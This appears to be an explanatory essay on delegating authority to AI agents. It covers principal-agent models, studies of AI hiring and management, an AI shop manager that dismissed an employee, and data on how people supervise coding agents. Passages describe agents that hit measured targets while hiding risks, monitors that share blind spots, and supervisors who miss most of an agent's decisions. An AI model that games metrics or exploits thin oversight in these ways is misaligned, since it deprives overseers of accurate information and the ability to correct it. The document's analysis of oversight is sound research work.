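The owner looks into only five of every 100 decisions, which might not be enough to reveal the change. If α has fallen to 0.8, there is a 33% chance that the owner will agree with the agent on all five. If α is still 0.95, there is a 23% chance of at least one disagreement, so a single disagreement is weak evidence that α has fallen. After 800 decisions and 40 checks, the owner could expect two disagreements if α were still 0.95 and eight if it had fallen to 0.8, a difference that would be easy to notice.

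A bakery owner would soon learn whether an agent sets prices well, because it might make 800 pricing decisions in a week. Decisions about opening new branches are much rarer, and an agent that prices croissants well may still have poor judgement about property. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes adjusting an AI's authority continuously as evidence about it comes in. This should work well for frequent decisions with quick results, but much less well for rare decisions with slow results, where mistakes may do the most harm.

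The owner could check results instead of decisions. If α has fallen, the bakery should earn less or become less popular. But Catalini and colleagues worry about agents whose work meets every target while failing to do what people wanted. Their examples are an investment fund that earns steady returns by taking hidden risks until it collapses, and a tutoring program that keeps students happy by giving them the answers. In their model, alignment falls as the gap widens between what agents can do and what people can feasibly check, unless work on safety makes up for it. They assumed this rather than observed it, but it is reasonable to expect mistakes to last longer where nobody looks for them.

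Owners could also use a second AI to check the first. This would be cheap, but Catalini and colleagues warn that two systems of the same design share blind spots, so the owner may become more confident without being any safer. A checker with a different design and instructions to argue against the first agent would probably do better. *Behavioural feasible set* describes earlier economic research in which advocates gave selective information, but competition between opposing advocates helped to correct it.

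Patel's fully automated firm is the extreme case. Because its shareholders know so much less than the AI in charge, E is close to 0 and e is close to 1, and the shareholders' payoff is α. In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel expects this to worsen conflicts between managers and owners. Shareholders would still see profits and losses. If profit is all they want, and it doesn't depend on hidden risks, they may learn most of what they need to know about α from these results. If they also care how the firm makes its money, they would need to know much more.

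An uninformed owner would still have some power. Aghion and Tirole note that such an owner can refuse to approve a project until the agent proves that it isn't one of the harmful ones. The owner has to be able to verify the proof, which is possible with a signed lease but not with a sales forecast. The bakery owner could, for instance, insist on a lease that allows the second branch to close after a year. That would limit the loss if the agent was wrong, though the owner still wouldn't know whether supplying cafés would have been better.

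## How well do AI systems manage people?

If the bakery's second branch opens, the agent that runs it will need to hire a baker, decide who works on Sundays and deal with anyone who keeps arriving late. Software already does parts of this job. *Algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate or discipline workers, became familiar through taxi and delivery apps and has since spread to more conventional workplaces. Most of these programs do one thing, such as drawing up a rota. A language model can also interview, explain, encourage and dismiss, so it could in principle do the whole job. The evidence is strongest on hiring. Researchers know less about how well AI coordinates a team, and the most detailed account of an AI doing the whole job comes from one small shop.

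### Interviewing and choosing staff

*Voice AI in Firms* (2025) reports a field experiment that the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned some applicants to an interview with a voice AI and others to one with a human recruiter, and let a third group choose. In every case, human recruiters assessed the interview and decided whom to hire.

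Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a person, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be in the job a month later. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The 18% and 17% increases are almost equal, so the firm hired more people after AI interviews, and those hires were about as likely to last the month as the others. The transcripts suggest this happened because the AI got applicants to reveal more that was relevant to the job.

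Applicants rated AI and human interviews about equally, and 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI. But this may not carry over to management, because an interview is short and applicants who dislike the interviewer don't have to speak to it again.

The AI in this experiment asked the questions and left the choice to people. Hoffman, Kahn and Li's *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) gives some idea of what happens when people can overrule a machine's choice. It followed 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. After the firms adopted the test, new staff stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner.

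Managers presumably overruled the test because they thought they knew something the test didn't capture. They must sometimes have been right, but on average their exceptions made the results worse, which suggests that bias or error outweighed whatever they knew. This counts against the expectation that having a human in the loop, a person who can change the machine's decision, will improve the results. The setting favoured the machine, though, because the firms hired for the same job repeatedly and could easily see who had left. A bakery that hires one head baker in ten years has too few cases to learn much about either its own judgement or the agent's.

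### Coaching workers and dividing up the work

A manager also has to help people do the job well. *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI at work (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), describes an experiment on AI assistance involving 5,179 customer support workers. Workers with the assistance resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and novices resolved 30% more. The most experienced workers benefited little, and the quality of their work fell slightly. A competent supervisor who knew the standard answers would probably have had roughly the same effect, but could not have helped thousands of people at once.

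In another experiment in the review, a telemarketing company had an AI find promising customers and pass them on to its 40 sales agents, who did the persuading. The best agents became more creative and sold more. The weaker ones slowed down, because the customers who reached them were harder to deal with. A good division of work can therefore hurt beginners, who may need some easy customers to learn on. A human manager might notice this and send them a few. An AI could do the same, but only if someone had made the beginners' development one of its goals.

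In their review, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report no measurable difference in performance when AI took the manager's place, though workers disliked it. The AI may have managed as well as a person, or the experiments may have been unable to detect a modest gap. Managing equally well would be enough for many employers, since the AI is cheaper. The reviewers also found that over 70% of experiments on AI at work used simple tasks with clear goals, which doesn't describe managing people well.

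A small experiment on leadership produced a clearer result. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the AI led the work and called on a person for help, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The AI broke the task into steps, tracked progress and turned to the person when it needed something only they could supply, such as a preference, a creative idea or permission. Each participant filled in a questionnaire beforehand about what they knew, what they were good at and which decisions needed their approval.

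Each of the 32 participants worked with an AI on two similar 15-minute tasks. The AI led one and the participant led the other. Half the participants planned trips within a budget, and half outlined stories. The AI was GPT-4o in both conditions.

| | AI leads | Person leads |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans: accuracy in meeting the constraints | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Stories: quality score from an AI judge, out of 100 | 68.4 | 58.6 |
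| Stories: share of comparisons won with human judges | 61% | 37% |
| Stories: mental effort reported by participants | 70.6 | 87.9 |

People got better results when the AI led. The story writers also found the work less tiring, and the travel planners' effort fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance. One participant complained of a "management burden" when leading the AI, because the AI required so much prompting and checking. Travel planners thought the AI listened better and seemed less cold when it was in charge.

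Much like the bakery owner, these participants kept their goals but let the AI decide what to do next. Some said they felt "carried along", which Tang and colleagues treat as a flaw that a few extra checkpoints could fix. The experiment reports only the statistically significant results, and the version led by a person may have done worse partly because it was an ordinary chat window in which people had to write good prompts. Each team also had only one person, so the AI never had to settle disputes or divide unpleasant shifts between people. However, GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones have the abilities that the result depends on.

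### What a good leader is worth

To judge whether AI leads people well, it helps to know how much good human leaders achieve. This is hard to measure because a mediocre manager with an excellent team looks like an excellent manager. In *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), David Deming and several colleagues addressed this by randomly assigning each manager to several teams in turn and accounting for the skills of each team's members. If a manager's teams kept doing better than expected from their members' skills, the manager was probably the cause.

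"How Do You Find a Good Manager?" found that a good manager affected a team's results about twice as much as a good worker did. People who volunteered to be in charge managed worse than people chosen by lottery, partly because the volunteers were overconfident, especially about their social skills. If companies tend to promote people who want to be managers, the average human manager may not be very hard for AI to outperform.

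Weidmann, Xu and Deming then used the same method in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents* (2025) to measure how closely skill at leading people matches skill at leading AI agents. The correlation was 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect match. Successful leaders of both people and AI agents asked more questions, took more turns in conversation, and scored higher on social intelligence, reasoning and decision-making. Their age, gender and education made no difference.

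A language model can at least imitate most of these habits. It can ask questions without effort, and it doesn't get impatient with the answers. But the experiment had people leading AI agents, so it doesn't show whether AI would lead people well. Unlike human team members, the AI agents also couldn't resent their leader or leave early. Researchers could settle the question fairly directly with the same design, by randomly assigning AI leaders to several human teams and comparing them with human leaders of the same teams. *Human Tool* compared an AI leader only with people directing themselves.

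### An AI shop manager in San Francisco

Teams in laboratory studies work together for minutes or hours, while a real manager has the same staff for months. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that Luna had dismissed an employee, apparently the first time a language model had done so.

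Luna started with a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. Andon Labs had rented the premises for three years at $7,500 a month, and told Luna to run a profitable shop there. Luna chose the products, including books, candles, games and art, and set the prices and opening hours, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. It also designed the branding and hired the staff. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes how Luna advertised on a jobs website and held about 20 video interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, with its camera off. When one applicant mentioned the camera, Luna explained that it was an AI and had no face. It turned down physics and computer science students because they had never worked in a shop.

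Luna's powers had limits. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay. A separate system checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts the company if Luna breaks them, and company staff can step in at any time. These limits still left room for Luna to manage badly. SFist (2026) reported that Luna prepared the shop for its opening day but did not schedule anyone to work there.

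Luna later wrote an employee handbook, after someone asked whether the shop had any rules. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. The policy was sensible, but according to Profile's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, the handbook then dropped out of the model's limited working memory. Luna therefore dealt with each late arrival as if there were no rule and the worker had never been late before.

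Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* describes an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts under Luna, an AI manager. One Sunday, when nobody else was working, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. Another time the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, and Luna replied that this was no problem, that the shop was always quiet then, and that there was no need to speed. The employee clocked in at 11:08. A good manager might have sent any one of Luna's considerate replies, but would not have kept sending the same reply for months.

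Luna could be strict about immediate problems. When the same employee announced a trip out during a shift, Luna ordered them to stay. A camera then showed the shop open, lit and empty, and Luna recorded a "significant performance issue". It could recognize an empty shop as a problem without remembering earlier events, but noticing that someone was always late required connecting events from different weeks, which Luna didn't do until a person asked.

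### Who really dismissed the employee?

Staff at Andon Labs prompted most of the steps that led to the decision. They first asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and noticed the repeated lateness, but recommended only a verbal warning on the grounds that nobody had yet taken any formal step, which was a fair reading of its own rules. A staff member then told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place offline and that something seemed to go wrong on every shift, and asked it to consider whether the shop was the right place for this person. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, admitted that this was a leading question. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

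In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Luna looked like the manager but had little real authority over the dismissal. The staff chose when to raise the matter, supplied the decisive fact and hinted at the answer. This reverses the bakery example, in which the owner signs whatever the agent proposes. The headlines should also be read with caution, because Luna did not discover that the employee had to be dismissed, and might have kept telling the employee to drive safely if nobody had intervened.

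News Anyway reports that Andon Labs replayed the dismissal with seven leading AI models, and the company claimed in its announcement that most would have made the same decision. But the decision was easy once someone had set out the facts, and Luna's failure was not looking for them. Petersson considered the decision fair because he thinks a human boss would have dismissed the employee much sooner.

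The problem persisted in July, when Luna was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna logged as "no issue". Memory may not be the only weakness, because a 91-minute delay is hard to overlook even on its own. Models trained to be agreeable to whoever is talking to them may also be poor at reprimanding people. That would be a serious fault in a manager, though training could presumably reduce it.

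By August the shop's bank balance had fallen from $100,000 to $61,186. Andon Labs blames this partly on lenient management and partly on Luna's limited business sense. But five months' rent came to $37,500, nearly as much as the entire drop, so the balance is little evidence of how well Luna managed its staff. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that people probably couldn't do much better than the company's AI at running a vending machine, but that job doesn't involve managing staff.

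The people who worked for Luna found it lenient and unsettling. Felix Carson, an employee at the shop, agreed that a human would have dismissed the latecomer earlier. Carson still found working for an AI repellent, but needed a job and so stayed. Carson also hoped that such managers would not become common. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* sums up the verdict of the company and its employees as "kind, but sometimes dumb".

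Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Willison (2026) describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The staff put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them and named it the "Hall of Shame".

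### When coordination becomes compliance

Many workers have more trouble correcting software whose instructions look reasonable than correcting a manager who makes an obvious mistake, such as ordering eggs for a café that can't cook them. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each at the places where they used AI. Five had a system that in effect managed them or their colleagues: two crew members at a chain, a recruiting director, a marketing manager and a supply chain analyst. Some of these systems set people's shifts or tasks, while others made recommendations that the organisation expected people to follow.

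One crew member described the scheduling system as "like a new manager". A human manager now came in once a week, mainly to check that the crew was following the system. Another crew member said that they obeyed for a while after each visit and then went back to doing things their own way. Lee and colleagues point to earlier research on warehouse workers who learned to get round the measures used to judge them while seeming to comply. Software that measures compliance can therefore make a workplace look well run when the staff have only learned what it measures.

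The recruiting director's team could reject the AI's recommendations, but only people who did so had to explain their choice, so that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". This loss of control is subtler than the crew's. The crew had instructions they could ignore, whereas the recruiters still made every decision but had a reason to make the one the AI suggested. If Hoffman, Kahn and Li are right that managers tend to make worse hires when they overrule tests, the firm may even hire better people as a result. But recruiters who expect to have to defend their objections will probably withhold good ones as well as bad ones.

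Workers also wanted to challenge patterns that no single decision revealed. One crew member asked why the same colleague was always at the bar when three people worked the same hours. Perhaps the system had rated that colleague as faster, but the crew couldn't tell. An explanation of one day's rota wouldn't have helped much, because each day's assignments could look reasonable even if the pattern over a month was unfair. The crew needed to know what data the system used and how often each person got each job.

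A human manager might have divided the work just as unfairly, but workers could have asked the manager about it. The same crew member missed talking to managers and colleagues, which had become much rarer. People had used those conversations to negotiate exceptions and learn how the workplace ran. In Lee and colleagues' summary, the system turned coordination into compliance. It still assigned everyone a location, but people had fewer chances to work out arrangements among themselves.

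The supply chain analyst, by contrast, complained about people who ignored the system, because each of them "breaks everything for everyone else". Both sides had a point. Someone who ignores the rota to get a nicer job may leave a colleague without help, and the person who gains can't always see who loses, though a better system might show them.

In the interviews, bank staff described software that approved or refused loans and left them to explain refusals they often didn't understand. One had watched two customers in very similar situations get opposite answers and could only apologise. If the bakery's agent cut someone's hours and left a shift supervisor to tell them, the supervisor would be in much the same position.

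The management cases involved only five people, so the study can't show how common any of this is. It also didn't compare these workplaces with similar ones under human managers, who can have favourites and dislike being contradicted too. It does help explain how performance could hold up while people are unhappy. Workers can follow instructions they don't trust, and a manager that looks only at output won't detect their distrust.

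### Who gets the enjoyable work?

A manager assigning work often has to choose between getting the best result and keeping the worker happy. Suppose a baker loves decorating cakes, but a machine does it slightly better. If the manager gives the decorating to the machine, the cakes improve, but the baker spends all day inspecting the machine's icing.

Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 200 people to act as managers and decide whether a human or an AI should do each of a series of projects. They told the participants how accurate each was likely to be, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their other work. They then put the same choices to 21 language models. Their model of the choices is

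Pr(assign to human) = σ(a + b × accuracy gap + c × enjoyment)

where the accuracy gap is the human's expected accuracy minus the AI's, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The ratio b/c works as an exchange rate. It gives the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy, so a higher figure means that the manager cares less about enjoyment.

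For people, it took about 3.5 points of the human's enjoyment to offset one point of the AI's advantage in accuracy. If the AI was 10 points more accurate, the human had to enjoy the project about 35 points more, on a scale that stopped at 100. People gave more weight to sparing someone a job they would hate, where 3.0 points of enjoyment offset a point of accuracy, than to giving someone a job they would love, where it took 4.1.

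Most of the models also sacrificed some accuracy for the worker's sake, but they differed widely. Thirteen of the 21 traded accuracy against enjoyment at a rate clearly different from people's, and eight of those gave less weight to enjoyment. Six models gave more weight to pleasure than to displeasure, while people did the opposite. An employer who changes AI supplier might therefore unintentionally change how staff spend their days.

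The differences between people and models grew in a second experiment with 600 new participants, in which Collins and colleagues labelled each project as low, medium or high stakes. People's exchange rate rose from 3.0 at low stakes to 6.1 at high stakes, so they still gave some weight to enjoyment at high stakes. The models' rates changed much more. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave more weight to the worker's enjoyment than people did. At high stakes, 19 gave it less weight than people did, and 11 had a rate above 20. A rate above 20 meant ignoring enjoyment whenever it conflicted with accuracy, because the smallest accuracy gap was five points and enjoyment could not exceed 100.

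An AI manager could thus be kinder than a person when little is at stake but completely indifferent when a lot is. Much would depend on who decides what counts as high stakes. A bakery owner who tells the agent that every cake is vital to the business may unintentionally make it ignore the baker's enjoyment. If the agent judges the stakes itself, then it also decides whether the baker's enjoyment counts.

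The participants were dealing with imaginary workers, though, so they could be generous without consequences. A real manager also has to consider whether an unhappy baker will leave. The models' answers might also change if they had a profit target, as Luna did.

### Would workers still dislike a better AI manager?

Some of the dislike of AI managers comes from their incompetence. They forgot the handbook, left people off the rota and kept ordering eggs, but all these faults look fixable. People don't seem to object to taking direction from software in itself, at least when it lasts only an hour. Most of the applicants in the Philippines chose the AI interviewer, and the participants in *Human Tool* preferred the AI when it led competently.

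Other complaints concern how employers use the software. Lee and colleagues recommend that employers let workers see how the system distributes jobs over time, give them a way to challenge those patterns together, and keep some of the conversations that the system replaced. A language model could help with the first two, since it can answer questions about the rota at any hour. The third is harder. Lee and colleagues cite research in which workers accepted an AI stand-in for their manager as an addition to talking to the manager but not as a replacement, so a better AI may not satisfy workers who miss those conversations.

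Better AI managers might also be less pleasant to work for. Luna was slow to dismiss people because it was bad at its job, and the employee who came in late benefited from that for months. A manager that never forgets a late arrival would be better for the owner, and perhaps for the colleague who has to cover the shift, but an employee with a sick child might prefer Luna. Petersson notes that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly, and worries that giving such models the power to dismiss people could create a future nobody wants to live in. Petersson also expects many people to work for AI soon, because AI will be able to create a lot of value but will still need people for physical work.

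Some people, like Carson, object to AI managers for reasons that have little to do with how well the AI performs. None of the experiments lasted long enough to show whether this dislike would fade as AI managers become ordinary or harden as people run out of alternatives.

AI managers may spread even if workers continue to dislike them. Suppose a human manager costs the bakery $60,000 a year, an AI manager costs $10,000, and both get the same work out of ten bakers who earn $40,000 each. With the AI, the bakery could raise each baker's pay by up to $5,000, or 12.5%, without spending more than it would with a human manager. Many people would put up with a boss they disliked for that. If one manager looks after fifty bakers, the same saving pays for a rise of only $1,000 each, or 2.5%, and the bakers might well refuse. Workers' dislike of AI managers would therefore protect human managers best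 where each one has a large team. But Carson stayed without a rise, and if most workers have as little choice, employers won't need to offer one.

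## Who directs the AI agents now in use?

Most people who work with AI agents give them orders, unlike Luna's staff, who took orders from one. Companies that supply agents can see how long the agents work and when people approve their actions or interrupt them. These records come mostly from programming, where people adopted agents early and can test their output.

### How long people leave an agent alone

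Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, including through its coding agent, Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude Code starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so people usually got control back within a minute. But the longest turns grew longer. One turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes in late September 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026.

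Turns lengthened smoothly, without sudden jumps when Anthropic released better models. This suggests that better models were not the only cause, and that people were also learning to trust the agent or giving it bigger jobs. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people allow them. That may be right, though Anthropic sells the agent and used Claude to classify much of the data. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined and others had returned from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

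Turn length is only a rough guide to who is directing. A faster model finishes the same job sooner, and someone who writes three pages of instructions directs a 40-minute turn more closely than someone who writes one line. Still, directing agents has become a large part of some people's work. According to a later Anthropic report, the average Claude Code user spent 20 hours a week with the tool.

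### From approving to interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, such as changing a file, but users can choose to let every action through automatically. People who had used the tool fewer than 50 times did so in about 20% of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

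People who approve every action can object before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Once they switch approval off, they have to step in while the agent is working. Anthropic therefore believes experienced users are actively monitoring their agents, and the extra interruptions support this. But experienced users may also attempt harder jobs, in which more goes wrong. And if they interrupt 9% of turns, the records can't show whether anyone was watching the rest.

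Anthropic also used Claude to sort the reasons for stopping. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped by itself | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
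| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People interrupted the agent mostly to correct its approach or because they had lost patience, and seldom to change what they wanted. The agent often stopped to let the user choose between approaches. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

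This is partly reassuring, because an agent that asks when it is unsure leaves the decision with a person. But the agent also decides what to ask and which options to offer, as the bakery's agent did with its three sites. The number of stops doesn't show whether people are making the important decisions, since an agent that asked about the colour of a button but decided for itself how long to keep customers' addresses would stop as often as one that did the reverse. Anthropic accepts that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

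Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. About 73% of the actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, seemed irreversible. People seemed to be less involved in complex work, which leaves more to decide. They seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest work, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. The true figures for human involvement are probably lower, because Claude sometimes detected a person who wasn't there.

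### Who runs several agents at once?

Most Codex users still direct one agent at a time. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex agents each user had working at once during one week in June 2026. About 64% of individual users and 67% of users in organisations never had more than one. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 11% never had more than one, and 29% had five or more at some point.

OpenAI's staff know the tool well, face no usage limits and have an employer that wants them to use it. Johnston and colleagues treat them as an early sign of how others may use agents once they become easier to adopt. That seems reasonable for software companies, but less so for a hospital, where nobody can run a treatment twice to see which version works. Use also varied widely within OpenAI. The median employee's agents worked for 2.5 hours on the day examined, while the heaviest 1% of users had about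 71 hours of agent work, equivalent to three agents running around the clock.

People also direct agents through written routines. A Codex "skill" is a reusable set of instructions for a task, such as laying out a team's monthly report. The share of Codex users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June. Someone who writes a skill directs every job that uses it, even when they aren't present. But OpenAI supplies some skills and colleagues share others, so a person may be giving an agent instructions they have never read.

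By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once and more than a tenth were running at least 16, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The work agents did each day for each researcher had grown from half of an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. A researcher who spent the whole workday checking that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it, down from two hours.

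Outside OpenAI, the gap between the heaviest users and the rest is also widening. According to OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work*, its models produced 8.3 times as much text and code per user at the top tenth of firms as at typical ones, up from 2.6 times in January. An average across all firms would therefore understate how much people at the top firms have to supervise.

### What a 27-hour time horizon means

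METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model should complete half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, were doubling about every 3.6 months.

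METR (2026) warned in a January post that a time horizon is not the length of time people can leave an agent alone. The 27 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually work much faster. A 50% success rate is also far too low for many purposes, since some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Someone who gives an agent ten tasks at its 50% horizon should expect about five failures, and may have to check all ten to find them.

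Time horizons also reveal little about who would choose the work. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a METR task, which takes programmers about eight hours, to speed up a program for trade executions while keeping all its functions. Somebody else has already decided that the program is worth speeding up and what must stay the same. According to METR's January post, none of its tasks at that time involved a continuing exchange with a person. A three-year horizon would therefore not show whether a model could do a three-year project alone or would need regular feedback from a manager.

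METR has since added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are still much better at work that a computer can grade.

Results from real workplaces are improving quickly too, but from a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success depended heavily on the type of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

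So OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of about three hours, rather than 27. Part of the difference may come from whose working speed is used to measure a task's length. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites an estimate that a specialist can be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers METR uses. At ten times the speed, a 27-hour task would take 2.7 hours. But Naam finds a larger gap when the agents have to be more reliable. At an 80% success rate, they could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests were more than 30 times higher.

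If agents are reliable only on short tasks, someone has to divide the job into such tasks and check the results. A person usually does this now, which limits how many agents each person can use.

### How many agents can one person follow?

Suppose an agent works for *N* minutes before it needs attention, and checking its work takes *C* minutes. One person can then keep this many agents busy:

1 + *N*/*C*

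A person who spends five minutes checking each turn can keep ten agents running if turns last 45 minutes, but only one if they last 45 seconds. Most turns are too short to make running agents in parallel worthwhile, which may help explain why so many users don't do it.

Better agents should be able to work for longer, but their work may also take longer to check. If an agent's turns doubled to 90 minutes and checks tripled to 15 minutes, one person could follow only seven agents instead of ten. METR similarly expects that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. This already happens at OpenAI, where agents need close supervision because assignments that look complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of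 two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

The formula also overstates what people can manage, because it assumes that they never tire, that they can switch between jobs instantly and that no two agents finish at the same time. Axios reports that a growing number of heavy users feel "mentally fried" from supervising several fast-moving agents at once. Quentin Rousseau, a co-founder of the software company Rootly, gets more done with agents but finds the stress of managing them very different from the satisfaction of an ordinary hard day's work. These accounts don't show how common the problem is or whether tired supervisors miss more mistakes.

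Even a supervisor who never tired would miss most of the agents' decisions. Suppose the bakery owner asks an agent for a web page where customers can order cakes. The agent has to decide how late a customer can cancel, whether to ask for a phone number and what happens when two people order the last cake. If each job involves 40 such decisions and an agent finishes three jobs a day, it makes 120 decisions a day. An owner with time to check 60 would see half of one agent's decisions, but only 5% of the 1,200 made by ten agents.

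Most of those decisions won't matter, but the owner has to know which ones do to look at the right 60, and usually finds out about the cancellation rule when a customer complains. The owner is no less careful than before and may be working harder.

### Do people intervene less because they trust agents or because they can't keep up?

A supervisor may make fewer corrections because the agent is making fewer mistakes or because the supervisor is missing more of them. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in a project and its supervisor catches eight. If a better agent makes only five and the supervisor catches four, corrections halve and one mistake is left. Corrections also halve if the agent stays the same but the supervisor takes on more projects and catches only four of the ten mistakes, which leaves six.

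Some evidence suggests that people intervene less because agents have become more reliable. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If people had intervened less only because they couldn't keep up with the agents' work, the success rate should have fallen. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could have counted tasks with unnoticed mistakes as successes.

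People's lower involvement in complex work is harder to explain by trust alone. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It also suggests that experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom, may assign a larger share of the complex tasks. Both trust and the number of steps may therefore contribute.

Experiments could help show whether people leave agents uninterrupted because they rightly trust them or because they can't keep up. Researchers could plant known mistakes in agents' work and measure how many supervisors catch when they run two agents, then five, then ten. Companies could ask independent experts to examine a random sample of the work that nobody interrupted. If the experts found few mistakes, the trust would be justified. If they found more mistakes in the work of people who ran more agents, those people probably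 weren't keeping up.

One can also lead to the other, as it did with the bakery owner's evening checks. Someone who rightly trusts two agents may add more until they can't check them all properly, and then may not want to go back. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power.

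### When an AI divides the work

An orchestrator is an AI system that divides work among other agents or people and checks the results. It can relieve an overloaded supervisor by taking over most of the supervising. For the cake-ordering page, it might work like this:

1. It turns the owner's request into a list of parts, such as the menu, the payment form and the confirmation email.
2. It works out which parts depend on others. The email can't list an order until the system has a way to record one.
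3. It assigns each part to an agent, with instructions, the files it needs and a description of what a finished part should do.
4. It runs the independent parts at the same time, tests each result and returns the failures with an explanation.
5. It joins the parts, tests the whole page and reports to the owner.

The owner now deals with one agent instead of ten, but the agents make as many decisions as before. The orchestrator now assigns the work and sets most of the subgoals, and the owner learns about these decisions only from its report. An orchestrator can also spread a mistake. If it wrongly assumes that customers will always collect their cakes, every agent will build for collection, and every part will pass a test based on the same assumption. If the agents had worked separately for the owner, one of them would probably have asked about delivery.

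A person may be better at noticing that a request makes no sense, because they know what it is for. An AI orchestrator can read everything the agents produce and never keeps an agent waiting. The usage data don't show which would do better overall, because Johnston and colleagues counted the agents that people ran and didn't measure how well the same agents would have worked under an AI. An AI led successfully in the *Human Tool* experiment, but it led a person rather than other agents. A fair comparison would give human and AI orchestrators the same agents, jobs and budget, and include both clear and vague requests. The vague requests would matter most, because knowing the purpose should help with those.

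With a good enough orchestrator, a software team could stop writing and reviewing code. The team would describe what the program should do, then judge it only by using and testing it. Software suits this better than most work because people can test a program before they release it. Anthropic notes that in law or medicine, checking the work may take considerable effort, and sometimes as much expertise as doing it.

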